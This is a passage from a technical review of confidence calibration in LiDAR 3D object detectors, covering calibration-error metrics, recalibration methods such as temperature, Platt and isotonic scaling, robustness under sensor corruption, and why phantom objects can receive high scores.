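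The choice of score threshold can reverse a ranking. Of five image detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at the customary threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. *Query2Uncertainty* reports the mean error over twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, and goes no higher because rare classes might then have no detections left. This avoids choosing a single arbitrary threshold but gives high-scoring boxes more weight, since a box that scores 0.65 enters all twelve calculations and a box that scores 0.07 enters only one.

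The number of bins also affects D-ECE. With a single bin, the 100 boxes have a mean score of 0.66 and a precision of 0.56, so D-ECE is 0.10 instead of 0.14 because the underconfident boxes cancel some of the overconfident ones. Many narrow bins prevent this but hold few boxes each. If a bin holds 25 boxes with a true precision of 0.5, its observed precision will typically be off by 0.1 by chance. D-ECE adds up absolute values, so these chance gaps do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated detector gets an error above zero. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* uses 20 bins when sorting by score only, and *Query2Uncertainty* uses 25, so small differences between their figures would mean little even if everything else matched.

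Lane also points out that with bins, a tiny change in one score can push a prediction across a boundary and make the error jump. *Beyond Classification* (2023) replaces the bins with a kernel estimate, which compares each box with a weighted average over boxes with similar scores. The paper also gives a single definition that covers D-ECE, which rates a match as yes or no at an IoU threshold, and LaECE, which uses the IoU itself.

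Class imbalance causes a similar problem. Suppose one bin holds 9,500 car boxes that are overconfident by 0.02 and 500 cyclist boxes that are overconfident by 0.30. The pooled error is 0.034, close to the figure for cars. If the cyclist boxes were underconfident by 0.30 instead, the pooled error would be only 0.004. Computing the error for each class and then averaging gives 0.16 in both cases. *Query2Uncertainty* averages by class because a few common classes dominate nuScenes. Averaging by class makes the result noisier, since a class with 40 detections counts as much as one with 40,000. Papers use the name D-ECE for both the pooled and the class-averaged error, although they are different quantities.

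### Judging accuracy and calibration together

Kuzucu and colleagues argue that the usual practice of combining D-ECE with AP can favour the wrong detector. They propose four principles, covering the choice of threshold, the information in the scores, the datasets and the training of the models being compared.

Their principle for thresholds is that accuracy and calibration should refer to the same boxes, with a threshold chosen separately for each detector. The papers they criticise computed D-ECE on boxes that scored above 0.3 but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. AP cannot supply a working threshold, because extra low-scoring boxes never reduce it and it is always highest with no threshold at all. Kuzucu and colleagues use the localisation-recall-precision error instead:

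LRP = (FP + FN + Σ(1 − IoU)) / (FP + FN + TP),

where FP, FN and TP count the false positives, missed objects and true positives, and the sum runs over the true positives. In the earlier scene with ten cars, eight of twelve boxes were correct at a low threshold and six of seven at a higher one. If the correct boxes have a mean IoU of 0.8, LRP is 7.6/14, or 0.54, at the low threshold and 6.2/11, or 0.56, at the high one. The low threshold is slightly better. The user picks the threshold with the smallest LRP on validation data and then measures calibration on the boxes that remain.

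One principle is that scores should carry detailed information about the quality of a box. D-ECE would reach zero if every true positive scored 1 and every false positive scored 0, but the user would then know nothing about how well each box fits. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore propose a variant, LaECE₀, which drops the minimum IoU and requires the score to equal the expected IoU. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should then score 0.48 rather than 0. This helps software that needs accurate positions, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an object is there, since the expected IoU again mixes doubt about existence with doubt about fit.

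They also warn against the common compromise of averaging D-ECE over several matching limits. Suppose a detector returns one box with an IoU of 0.6 and a score of p. With a required IoU of 0.5, the box is correct and the error is 1 − p. With a required IoU of 0.75, it is wrong and the error is p. The average is 0.5 for every p, so no score is better than any other. Averaging over the four nuScenes distance limits would have the same defect for a box whose centre is 1.5 metres off, because the box is wrong at two of the limits and correct at the other two.

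The remaining principles concern fair comparison. A recalibration should be fitted on data from the same source as the test data, and a separate test should use changed conditions. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different image collection, the COCO detector's D-ECE worsened from 12.8% to 14.2%. The detectors also need proper training. Earlier papers had trained a baseline detector on Cityscapes, a set of street images, with settings meant for the much larger COCO, and reported a D-ECE of 13.8%. Training it for longer on larger images reduced this to 2.9%, better than the 4.0% that a method designed for calibration achieved with the same training.

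All of this evidence comes from camera images. *Query2Uncertainty* extends part of it to 3D. It calibrates and tests on separate portions of the nuScenes validation data and also tests on corrupted sensor data, but it averages over thresholds instead of selecting one per detector.

### What an average hides

Suppose a detector has made 10,000 perfectly calibrated detections, and then reports ten phantom objects, each with a score of 0.95. To see what happens to D-ECE, it helps to use a form of the equation that Kuzucu and colleagues derive:

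D-ECE = (1/N) Σ_b | Σ_TP (p − 1) + Σ_FP p |.

Within each bin, a true positive contributes its score minus 1 and a false positive contributes its score. In a calibrated bin, these contributions add up to zero. The ten phantoms, each scored 0.95, add 9.5 to one bin, which raises D-ECE from 0 to 9.5/10,010, or about 0.1%. At 20 boxes per frame, this small error corresponds to one high-scoring phantom in every 50 frames.

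Phantoms can even lower D-ECE. If the top bin holds 1,000 boxes with a mean score of 0.95, of which 960 are correct, and all the other bins are perfectly calibrated, the top bin is slightly underconfident and D-ECE is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Adding the ten phantoms brings the sum of the scores in that bin to 959.5, against 960 correct boxes, so D-ECE falls by 95%, to 0.00005, even though the detector has become more dangerous.

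Even a calibrated detector is wrong about one in twenty of the boxes it scores at 0.95, so a finer formula would not eliminate confident false positives. Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) does not measure whether these errors are scattered or share a cause, such as a type of reflection that produces a phantom every time. To find out, evaluators have to list the high-scoring false positives and check what was at each location.

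Grouping the boxes by another property as well as score can reveal some of the miscalibration that grouping by score alone hides. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* gives an artificial example in which a detector's scores are least well calibrated near the edges of the image. A correction based on the score alone reduced the ordinary ECE from 7.3% to 1.1%, but an error computed separately for each image region only fell from 11.2% to 8.7%. A correction that also used the position of the box reduced the regional error to 3.3%, although its ordinary ECE was higher, at 2.2%. The original definition of D-ECE includes the position and size of the box for this reason, but many later papers group by score only. For LiDAR, distance from the sensor would be an obvious property to add. However, each extra property multiplies the number of bins, and eight bins for each of three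 quantities make 512.

### Missed objects

Since missed objects have no score, D-ECE stays the same whether the detector misses one pedestrian or a thousand. LaECE has the same gap. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* calls this local calibration, because it concerns only the boxes that the detector returns. Global calibration would also require the places without a box to be as empty as their implied score of 0 suggests. One of the paper's proposed measures is

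QGC = Σ_TP (p − 1)² + Σ_FP p² + FN,

in which every missed object costs as much as a false positive with a score of 1.

The paper tested these measures on YOLOv5, an image detector. Adding missed objects left D-ECE flat but clearly worsened the scores on the new measures. As the test images became noisier and blurrier, the new measures rose steadily, while D-ECE rose a little and then fell. A detector that stops reporting difficult objects can look better calibrated on the objects it still reports.

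QGC, however, depends on detection performance as well as calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated box with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 to the total on average. The total is zero only if the detector finds every object and is certain and right every time. A high value can therefore come from poor calibration, poor detection or both. Reporting D-ECE alongside a count of missed objects distinguishes these causes.

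### The top class or all classes

Most calibration measurements cover only the highest-scoring class, since that is usually all a detector outputs. Lane distinguishes this from two stricter conditions. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class to be right separately, and full multiclass calibration requires the whole set of probabilities for an object to be right together.

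Suppose a detector gives each of 100 boxes a score of 0.70 for "car", 0.25 for "cyclist" and 0.05 for "pedestrian". If 70 of them are cars, the top-class score is perfectly calibrated and its D-ECE is 0. This is true even if the other 30 are all pedestrians, in which case the detector has understated the chance of a pedestrian by a factor of six. Lane notes that this matters for safety when the right action depends on a less likely outcome with severe consequences. For example, a vehicle might well slow down for a 30% chance of a pedestrian but not for a 5% chance.

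The scores for all classes together also help estimate whether an object exists. If a box has calibrated probabilities of 0.5 for "truck" and 0.4 for "bus", the probability that it contains one of the two is 0.9, although the top score is only 0.5. CenterPoint's raw scores can't be added this way because they need not sum to 1. For image detectors, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) changes the final processing step to keep the scores for all classes, then calibrates them with isotonic regression. It then computes a probability for "background", which means the box contains no object of any listed class.

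*Calibrating the Full Predictive Class Distribution of 3D Object Detectors* (Schröder, Schlüter and Lienkamp, 2025) proposes a calibration measure for LiDAR detectors that covers both the top class and the secondary classes. It also proposes an extra training loss that penalises miscalibration across all classes. Combining this loss with isotonic regression gave the best calibration for the top and secondary classes in CenterPoint and a similar detector, PillarNet. The same method could not calibrate the top and secondary classes together in a third detector, DSVT-Pillar.

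## How well calibrated are LiDAR detectors, and does recalibration survive changed conditions?

In 2019, Feng and colleagues measured the calibration of a LiDAR detector and knew of no earlier work on recalibrating any object detector. They trained a modified version of PIXOR, a single-stage network that finds cars on an overhead map, on about half of KITTI's labelled training scenes and checked its scores on the rest. The detector was overconfident below a score of about 0.7 and underconfident above it, with an average gap of 0.109 between its scores and how often its detections were correct.

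The focal loss also makes low scores too high and high scores too low, so it is a plausible cause. On its own, though, it would put the crossover at 0.5, and Feng and colleagues did not trace the cause. They found that calibration can get worse during training even as accuracy improves. Their detector outputs an uncertainty for each dimension of a box as well as a class score. The error in a car's estimated position fell throughout training, but the calibration error of the matching uncertainty tended to rise after the 65th of 145 passes through the data. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a network may therefore pick a badly calibrated one.

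Adjusting the class scores after training with isotonic regression reduced their calibration error from 0.109 to 0.005. That result comes from the same city and sensor as the training data, which are the easiest conditions for recalibration.

### Three ways to adjust a score

Recalibration adjusts a detector's confidence scores without changing the detector. A developer runs the detector on labelled scenes not used in training and records each box's score and whether the box was correct. The developer then fits a function to these pairs and uses it to convert later scores into new ones.

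The scenes used for recalibration must be new to the detector because its scores look better on training data than they will in use. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes the extreme case, in which a classifier ranks every positive training example above every negative one. Isotonic regression fitted to those scores would jump directly from 0 to 1, so it would give nearly every new prediction a probability of 0 or 1.

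Temperature scaling fits a single number, T. It converts a score p to its log-odds, ℓ = log(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts back:

q = σ(ℓ/T), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

T is usually set to the value that makes the observed outcomes most likely. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. If the plain two-class focal loss were the only source of miscalibration, a T of about 0.36 would correct nearly all of it, because that loss shrinks the log-odds to a little over a third of their true value.

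Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of T, which limits the errors it can correct. In Feng and colleagues' detector, scores between 0.5 and 0.7 needed to come down and scores above 0.7 needed to go up, and no single T can do both. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to 0.041, about eight times the error that remained after isotonic regression.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

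q = σ(aℓ + b).

With a = 2 and b = −0.85, a score of 0.7 is unchanged, 0.6 drops to 0.49 and 0.9 rises to 0.97. The PIXOR detector needed this kind of correction, although Feng and colleagues did not try Platt scaling. Platt scaling is limited because its curve always has the same basic shape. If scores are too high around 0.3, right around 0.5 and too high again around 0.8, no choice of a and b will correct them.

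Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being correct. It picks the non-decreasing function m that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − m(sᵢ))²,

where sᵢ is the score of box i, and yᵢ is 1 if the box is correct and 0 if it is not. Zadrozny and Elkan first used it to calibrate classifiers in 2002, according to *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023), which adds that the same function also minimises the cross-entropy.

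A short procedure finds the solution by merging neighbours that are in the wrong order. For example, suppose six boxes have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 after the second box, so the procedure merges the second and third boxes at their average, 0.5. The fourth box's outcome, 0, is below that average, so the procedure adds it to the group, and the average falls to 1/3. The fitted values are 0 for the first box, 1/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two.

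Six boxes are too few, since this function would turn every score of 0.8 into certainty. More flexible functions need more data to fit. Feng and colleagues found that both of their methods still worked with 1% of the recalibration data, but with 0.4%, isotonic regression got much worse while temperature scaling still worked. For a LiDAR detector with ten classes and a separate function for each, *Query2Uncertainty* counts 10 fitted numbers for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 1,364 for isotonic regression.

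All three methods normally preserve the order of boxes within a class, except that isotonic regression creates ties, so they barely change AP. They can make a threshold of 0.8 mean what a user expects, but they cannot move a false box below a true one if the detector scored the false box higher.

### Results on familiar data

For CenterPoint, the best evidence comes from Schröder and colleagues, who compared calibration methods applied during or after training. They proposed two training losses, one that penalises miscalibration across all classes and one that penalises it for the top class alone. Training with the all-class loss and then applying isotonic regression worked best for CenterPoint and PillarNet, but this combination could not calibrate DSVT-Pillar's top and secondary classes together.

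Such a failure can arise when a recalibration function takes only the score as input. Suppose a class scored 0.3 is correct 40% of the time when it is the top class and 10% of the time when it is the runner-up. The function must map both to the same new value, so it can't correct both. This may or may not be what goes wrong in DSVT-Pillar, but it means joint calibration can't be assumed in any detector.

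Many two-stage detectors also predict how well each box overlaps a real object. In *Demystifying IoU score prediction in 3D LIDAR-based object detectors*, Berthoumieux and Aldea (2025) tested that prediction in a family of freely available two-stage networks and concluded that using it as a confidence score is "poorly justified". Two-stage CenterPoint multiplies such a score into its final confidence.

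*Query2Uncertainty*, by a team at RWTH Aachen University, has the most detailed figures for LiDAR. Its LiDAR detector combines SECOND, an encoder for point clouds, with a transformer that starts from 900 learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from the feature map and becomes one candidate object, with a box and class scores. CenterPoint uses a heatmap instead, so the figures do not carry over to it directly, though both kinds of detector learn their class scores with a focal loss.

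The team trained the detector on nuScenes, fitted the recalibration functions on the first 40% of the validation data, and measured D-ECE on the other 60%. To test bad conditions, they used MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that applies artificial damage to the nuScenes validation data at three levels of severity. Six kinds of damage affect the LiDAR detector: snow, fog, motion blur, missing beams, missing points and spatial misalignment. The team fitted all the functions on undamaged data and fixed them before this test.

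| Recalibration | D-ECE on nuScenes | D-ECE on corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature, one for all classes | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Temperature, one per class | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Platt, one for all classes | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| Platt, one per class | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Isotonic, one for all classes | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Isotonic, one per class | 1.9% | 7.1% |

Even on ordinary data, without fog or snow, the uncalibrated error is a large 15.5%. Anyone who read the detector's scores as probabilities would be off by about 15 percentage points on average. In the team's example reliability diagram, the uncalibrated detector is overconfident.

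Fitting a separate function for each class matters more than the choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. A single function for all ten classes mostly fits cars and the few other classes that supply most of the boxes. Rare classes remain miscalibrated, and their errors count as much as those of common classes when D-ECE is averaged over classes. With one function per class, Platt scaling does almost as well as isotonic regression with about a seventieth as many fitted parameters.

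Applied per class, temperature scaling leaves an error of 7.8% and Platt scaling leaves 2.3%. The two methods differ only in the shift b that Platt scaling adds, so much of this detector's miscalibration must be a general tendency to score too high. Temperature scaling cannot remove this tendency because it only stretches or shrinks the scores around 0.5.

### Ensembles and dropout

Combining the outputs of several networks, instead of correcting one, might give better confidence scores. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by running one network several times and switching off a random share of its units each time. The combined score stays high where the outputs agree and should fall where they disagree.

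Neither ensembling nor dropout helped in the Aachen team's tests. The uncalibrated LiDAR detector had a D-ECE of 15.5%, compared with 16.0% for the six-member ensemble and 16.5% for six dropout runs. Mean AP also fell, from 54.5 to 50.8 with the ensemble and to 51.8 with dropout.

The trouble comes from combining the outputs. Each run returns its own list of boxes, and a clustering step has to group the boxes that refer to the same object before averaging their scores. In crowded nuScenes scenes, where traffic cones and barriers stand close together, this step merged neighbouring objects. The team points out that earlier work with these methods used KITTI, which has three classes and sparser scenes. Doubling the number of runs to twelve with the team's camera-based detector did not improve the results.

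This is evidence against one way of using ensembles, not against using disagreement as a warning sign. Disagreement may well work better in a detector that reliably matches boxes across runs. The comparison also covers only undamaged data, while ensembles are attractive mainly for how they might behave on unfamiliar input.

Two methods that build calibration into training did no better here. CalDETR left D-ECE at 15.5%, and TCD raised it to 18.2%. The team attributes these poor results to the methods' origin in 2D image detection. Schröder and colleagues, by contrast, designed their losses for 3D detectors.

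### When conditions change

On corrupted data, the best recalibrated versions of the LiDAR detector had an error of about 7%, three to four times their error on ordinary data. The uncalibrated detector's error on the corrupted data was 22.5%, so recalibration still removed more than two thirds of it.

*Query2Uncertainty* describes the result more pessimistically, saying that the calibration quality of the standard methods drops under corruption and "is close to that of the uncalibrated model". Its own table contradicts this for the LiDAR detector. Even the functions shared by all classes cut the error by about 30%, from 22.5% to between 15.7% and 15.8%. Per-class isotonic regression removed more error on corrupted data (15.4 percentage points) than on ordinary data (13.6 points).

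The remark fits the team's second detector, PETR, better. PETR uses only camera images, and its uncalibrated error under corruption was 13.0%. Recalibrating with a function shared by all classes only reduced the error to between 12.0% and 12.3%. Isotonic regression per class reduced it to 7.4%, again a substantial improvement. Recalibration can therefore still help in bad weather, although the remark on its own suggests that it is pointless.

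Feng and colleagues found much the same in 2019 with a different kind of change. They fitted their recalibration functions on KITTI and applied them to nuScenes, which was recorded in different cities and weather with a different sensor. Without recalibration, the calibration error on nuScenes, averaged over the class score and the box uncertainties, was 0.218. Isotonic regression reduced it to 0.120 and temperature scaling to 0.126. Recalibration therefore still helped, but isotonic regression left more than ten times as much error on nuScenes as on KITTI, where the average was 0.011.

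A correction fitted under one set of conditions can make scores more or less accurate under another, depending on whether the detector was originally overconfident or underconfident. Suppose an overconfident detector scores 1,000 boxes at 0.8 and only 600 are correct. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.6. If fog then reduces the number of correct boxes to 500, the recalibrated score is too high by 0.1, but the raw score would have been too high by 0.3. Now suppose the detector was underconfident, and 900 of the boxes were correct. Recalibration raises the score to 0.9. If fog then reduces the number of correct boxes to 750, the recalibrated score is too high by 0.15, but the raw score would have been too high by only 0.05.

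The Aachen team's LiDAR detector appears to belong to the first kind. It was overconfident to begin with, so lowering its scores moved them in the right direction for damaged data too. The PIXOR detector's scores above 0.7 belong to the second kind, and a recalibration fitted in good weather could make their calibration worse. This happened with the image detector described earlier, whose D-ECE worsened after isotonic regression on a different image collection.

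A detector can be recalibrated with a small amount of labelled data from the new conditions. Using 1% of the nuScenes data, Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 0.030 with isotonic regression and 0.078 with temperature scaling. But a vehicle that drives into a snowstorm has no labelled data from that snowstorm. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, calls recalibration without such labels difficult, because temperature scaling and similar methods assume that the fitting data resemble the data in use. It also notes that miscalibration can vary by class, object size and region, so a single correction for "bad weather" may not suit all objects.

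Recalibrating the scores also does not recover objects the detector has missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on camera images with artificial fog in which isotonic regression improved location-aware calibration, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. The review also describes another camera study in which a detector's errors in unfamiliar conditions were mostly missed objects. D-ECE does not count missed objects, so a detector could have a D-ECE of 7% on corrupted LiDAR data even if it no longer detected half the pedestrians.

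In practice, a developer might choose a confidence threshold so that no more than 5% of the accepted boxes are wrong, and would want to know whether this still holds in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports a documented search that found no LiDAR detection studies testing whether a threshold chosen under one condition meets its limit under another. One study it lists chooses a separate threshold for each type of simulated sensor damage, but that requires knowing which type is present.

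### Adjusting for unfamiliar input

Standard recalibration treats a score of 0.8 the same in snow and in sunshine. The Aachen team tries to distinguish the two cases by measuring how closely a candidate object resembles real objects from the training data.

The measurement uses the detector's queries, each of which ends up as a list of 256 numbers. The team ran the detector on its training data, kept the queries that led to true positives, and fitted a separate normalizing flow to those of each class. A normalizing flow is a network that learns how densely examples fill each part of a space and can then return the density at any point. The higher the density at a query, the more queries from correctly detected objects it resembles.

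In use, the method computes the density for each new query, takes the logarithm, and expresses it as a number z, which is the distance from the average on the calibration data in standard deviations. This number then adjusts the recalibration. For temperature scaling, the formula is

T(z) = T · [1 + γ tanh(s·z)],

where s is fitted on the calibration data and γ limits the size of the adjustment. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so with the team's choice of γ = 0.2 the temperature can change by at most 20%. If T is 2, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 for an object of average familiarity. The largest possible increase, to T = 2.4, lowers that to 0.71. The limit is deliberate, because the team wanted to prevent a strange query from causing a wild correction, but it also means the method can't do much about a confident mistake.

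Platt scaling gets the same kind of adjustment to both its slope and its shift. Isotonic regression has no small set of numbers to adjust, so the team first combines the score and z in a weighted sum and fits the non-decreasing function to that. This version can change the order of the boxes, because two boxes with the same score may have different densities. Mean AP was 54.4 with the density-aware methods and 54.5 with the standard ones.

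On corrupted data, the density adjustment lowered the D-ECE of Platt scaling per class from 7.0% to 6.8%, and that of isotonic regression per class from 7.1% to 6.9%. These are small gains, and they are averages over six kinds of damage that do not all point the same way:

| Damage to the LiDAR data | Isotonic, per class | Density-aware isotonic, per class |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| Fog | 6.4% | 7.0% |
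| Motion blur | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Missing beams | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Missing points | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Spatial misalignment | 11.0% | 9.3% |

The density adjustment improved calibration with missing beams and misalignment but worsened it in snow and fog. *Query2Uncertainty* states that its methods consistently outperform the standard ones under distribution shift, but for the LiDAR detector's class scores, this is true on average and not in every condition.

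The density adjustment helped much more when one isotonic function covered all classes, cutting the error from 15.7% to 10.0% on corrupted data and from 9.9% to 5.2% on ordinary data. Since it helped so much even without corruption, the density probably carries some information about the object's class, which the shared function otherwise lacks. Fitting one function per class does better, with errors of 7.1% on corrupted data and 1.9% on ordinary data, and needs no density estimate.

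The team also tested a change of location, but only with the camera detector, which they trained and recalibrated on Boston scenes and tested on Singapore scenes. The uncalibrated D-ECE was 10.1%. Per-class isotonic regression reduced it to 5.1%, and the density-aware version reduced it to 3.6%. This improvement is more convincing than any of the per-class results on corrupted LiDAR data, and the test would be worth repeating with a LiDAR detector.

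Speed is a smaller concern. The normalizing flow took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the queries as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, took 0.6 milliseconds and gave a D-ECE of 7.0% for the LiDAR detector, compared with the flow's 6.8%. The simpler mixture seems the better choice for a vehicle.

### A phantom car is not corrupted data

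The corruption tests degrade recordings of real scenes. Removing beams makes a real car harder to recognise, and misalignment moves its points. With isotonic regression per class, the location-aware error was 20.3% for misalignment and 7.8% to 11.7% for the other kinds of damage. The high error for misalignment may come largely from real objects whose boxes are in the wrong place. None of the six kinds is designed to put a compact, car-shaped group of points on an empty road, and the tests do not include spray from other vehicles, which can cause ghost detections.

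The published calibration errors also pool all false positives, so D-ECE on corrupted data does not show whether a detector reports phantoms or how serious the problem is.

Label errors also make calibration harder to judge. *LMD* (2023) presents an add-on that estimates the quality of a LiDAR detector's predictions without retraining the detector, and also uses it to find annotation errors in KITTI and nuScenes. If annotators missed real cars that the detector found, those detections count as false positives, and a recalibration function fitted to the labels lowers high scores even though the cars exist.

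Even with perfect labels, a recalibration function that takes only the score as input cannot distinguish phantoms from real objects. If the detector gives both a real car and a phantom car 0.9, both get the same new score. In the example scenes that Feng and colleagues show, recalibration lowered the scores of false positives and raised those of true positives. This happened because the false positives in those scenes already had low scores. Their detector was underconfident above 0.7, so recalibration would have raised the score of a phantom at 0.9 along with those of the real cars.

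Density-aware recalibration uses more than the score, so it might lower the score of a phantom that produces unusual features. But the density estimate comes from queries that led to true positives. If a group of points on an empty road produces much the same features as a real car, those features fall in a high-density region, and the method would not flag them as unfamiliar.

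## Why can a plausible shape score high where no object exists?

A LiDAR detector's confidence score reflects how closely the features at a location resemble those of labelled objects in the training data. The detector has no separate test for whether an object exists. If a group of points on an empty road produces the same features as a car, the detector scores it as it would a real car.

That score may have been correct during training. Suppose a certain pattern of features appears 1,000 times in the training scenes and belongs to a labelled car 990 times. A score of 0.99 is then right for those scenes. If something absent from those scenes later adds 500 phantoms with the same pattern, only 990 of 1,500 such boxes contain a car, or 66%. The detector still outputs 0.99 because its score depends on the pattern, not on how often the pattern now belongs to a car. The focal loss also distorts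 the score.

### Patterns missing from the training data

Training penalises high scores where there is no object to detect, so the network learns to give low scores to the asphalt, walls and trees in its training scenes. It gets no correction for patterns that never appear in those scenes.

In *LS-VOS*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) argue that one cause of overconfidence in LiDAR detectors is training only on data from known classes, which can produce open decision boundaries. For example, a detector might use a single feature, with values around 1 for background and between 4 and 6 for cars. A boundary at 2.5 separates the training examples perfectly. An input with a value of 40 also lies on the car side, and it may score higher than any real car, although nothing in the training data looked like it. A closed boundary would accept only values near 4 to 6, but no training example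 teaches the network to set an upper limit.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem is general for ReLU networks, a common type of classifier. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If you multiply an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually stays in one region. From there, the network's raw output for each class is a straight line in α. Unless two lines have the same slope, the gap between the highest and the rest grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1.

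For example, let the raw output be 2α + 1 for "car" and α + 3 for "background". At α = 1 the outputs are 3 and 4, and the network gives "car" a probability of 0.27. At α = 10 they are 21 and 13, and the probability is 0.9997. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap between the outputs and lowers the probability to 0.98, but at α = 20 it is back above 0.999. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that works only on the classifier's output can recognise such inputs.

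The theorem guarantees high confidence in some class, but that class may be "background". In a detector that scores each class separately, the score for "car" could approach 0 as easily as 1. Hein and colleagues point out that arbitrarily high confidence requires input values that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. LiDAR inputs are similarly bounded, because detectors discard points beyond a set distance.

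Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, give all classes nearly equal confidence far from the training data. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident predictions on them. This also reduced confidence on unrelated photographs and left the error on the original task about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network. It proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot become arbitrarily high, and that in ReLU networks the extra class dominates far from the training data.

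All of this helps explain why a very strange input can get a high score. A phantom that closely resembles a car is a different case, because its features may lie in the middle of those from real cars, in which case even a closed boundary would accept it.

### Evidence that the score leaves out

A LiDAR detector also underuses information that could help it judge a box. *GACE* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2023) traces this to designs adopted from image detectors. In a photograph, an object's apparent size depends on its distance, so an image detector should recognise objects at any scale. LiDAR measures size in metres, and a pedestrian box three metres wide is almost certainly wrong, but the standard design makes little use of this.

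The detector loses some information when it sorts points into voxels or pillars, such as the exact number of points in a box and how they are spread. More is lost in the detection head, which usually computes the box's size and heading separately from its score, as CenterPoint's first stage does. The score also depends mainly on features from a small area around the object, without explicit information about its neighbours. A half-hidden vehicle is more likely to be real if it stands in a line of traffic facing the same way, but the detector scores each vehicle largely on its own.

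Schinagl and colleagues estimated what better scores could achieve by imagining an oracle that sorts a detector's boxes perfectly into true and false positives. For SECOND, a voxel-based detector, the oracle would raise AP on the Waymo dataset by 3.96 points for vehicles, 10.71 for pedestrians and 13.74 for cyclists. These gains would come from the scores alone, because the oracle doesn't add or move any boxes. Pedestrians and cyclists gain more because they return fewer LiDAR points and cause more false positives. About 30% of the labelled pedestrians in the Waymo data have fewer than 20 LiDAR points.

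A handful of phantom vehicles among thousands of correct boxes barely changes AP or D-ECE, so the small gain for vehicles does not mean that phantom vehicles are harmless.

GACE is a small add-on network that replaces a detector's scores after the fact. Schinagl and colleagues ran each detector once over the training scenes, collected its boxes and labelled each one as a true or false positive. GACE learns to predict these labels from three sets of information:

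- the box itself, with its position, size, heading, distance, original score and the side that faces the sensor
- the points inside it, with their number and, along each axis, their mean, spread and extremes
- the other detections within 40 metres, with their class, distance, direction and relative heading.

It needs no access to the detector's internal features and takes about 2 milliseconds per point cloud. AP rose for every class in all six detectors that Schinagl and colleagues tested, including these three:

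| Detector | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.93 → 71.56 | 65.67 → 71.71 | 58.78 → 67.22 |
| CenterPoint | 72.87 → 74.49 | 74.48 → 78.62 | 71.69 → 73.64 |
| PV-RCNN++ | 77.30 → 77.42 | 78.91 → 79.59 | 70.95 → 73.26 |

For SECOND, GACE achieved more than half of the oracle's gain for pedestrians and cyclists, but only about a sixth for vehicles. The remaining vehicle false positives evidently have sizes, points and neighbours much like those of true positives. PV-RCNN++ gained least, which fits the explanation, because it also uses the individual points and so loses less detail to the grid.

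Most of the improvement came from the box and its points. With these alone, SECOND's mean AP on Waymo's harder difficulty level rose from 59.0 to 62.7. It reached 60.3 with the neighbours alone and 63.4 with both. Also training GACE to predict the box's overlap with a real object raised mean AP to 63.7. Schinagl and colleagues then applied GACE, trained on SECOND's Waymo detections, to a different detector on KITTI, which was recorded with a different sensor in a different place. Without retraining GACE, pedestrian AP rose by 7.4 points, while car AP stayed the same.

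These results show that ordinary detectors leave useful evidence unused, but they do not show that GACE's scores are probabilities. Schinagl and colleagues optimised GACE to separate true from false positives and did not report its calibration error. They also trained it with the focal loss on the detector's own training scenes, where a detector's boxes look better than they will in use.

GACE's effect on phantoms is also unknown, because its false positives include poorly fitted boxes around real objects. A phantom with the size and point distribution of a real car would probably pass its checks. A phantom in a line of parked cars could be even harder to reject, because its neighbours would make it look more plausible than one standing alone.

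Detectors usually ignore empty space as well. A laser beam that returns from a wall 30 metres away has crossed 30 metres of free air. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, point out that a detector given only points cannot distinguish empty space that the beams crossed from space hidden behind a wall, because neither contains any points. They traced each beam through a grid, marked every voxel as free, occupied or unknown, and gave this map to PointPillars as a second input. In a single-sweep version, the map raised mean AP on nuScenes from 20.5 to 21.9 and pedestrian AP from 38.2 to 45.7.

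This kind of map could help a detector reject a box that extends into space the beams crossed. It helps less against phantom points, because the method marks any voxel that contains a return as occupied, whatever caused the return.

### Pasting objects into other scenes

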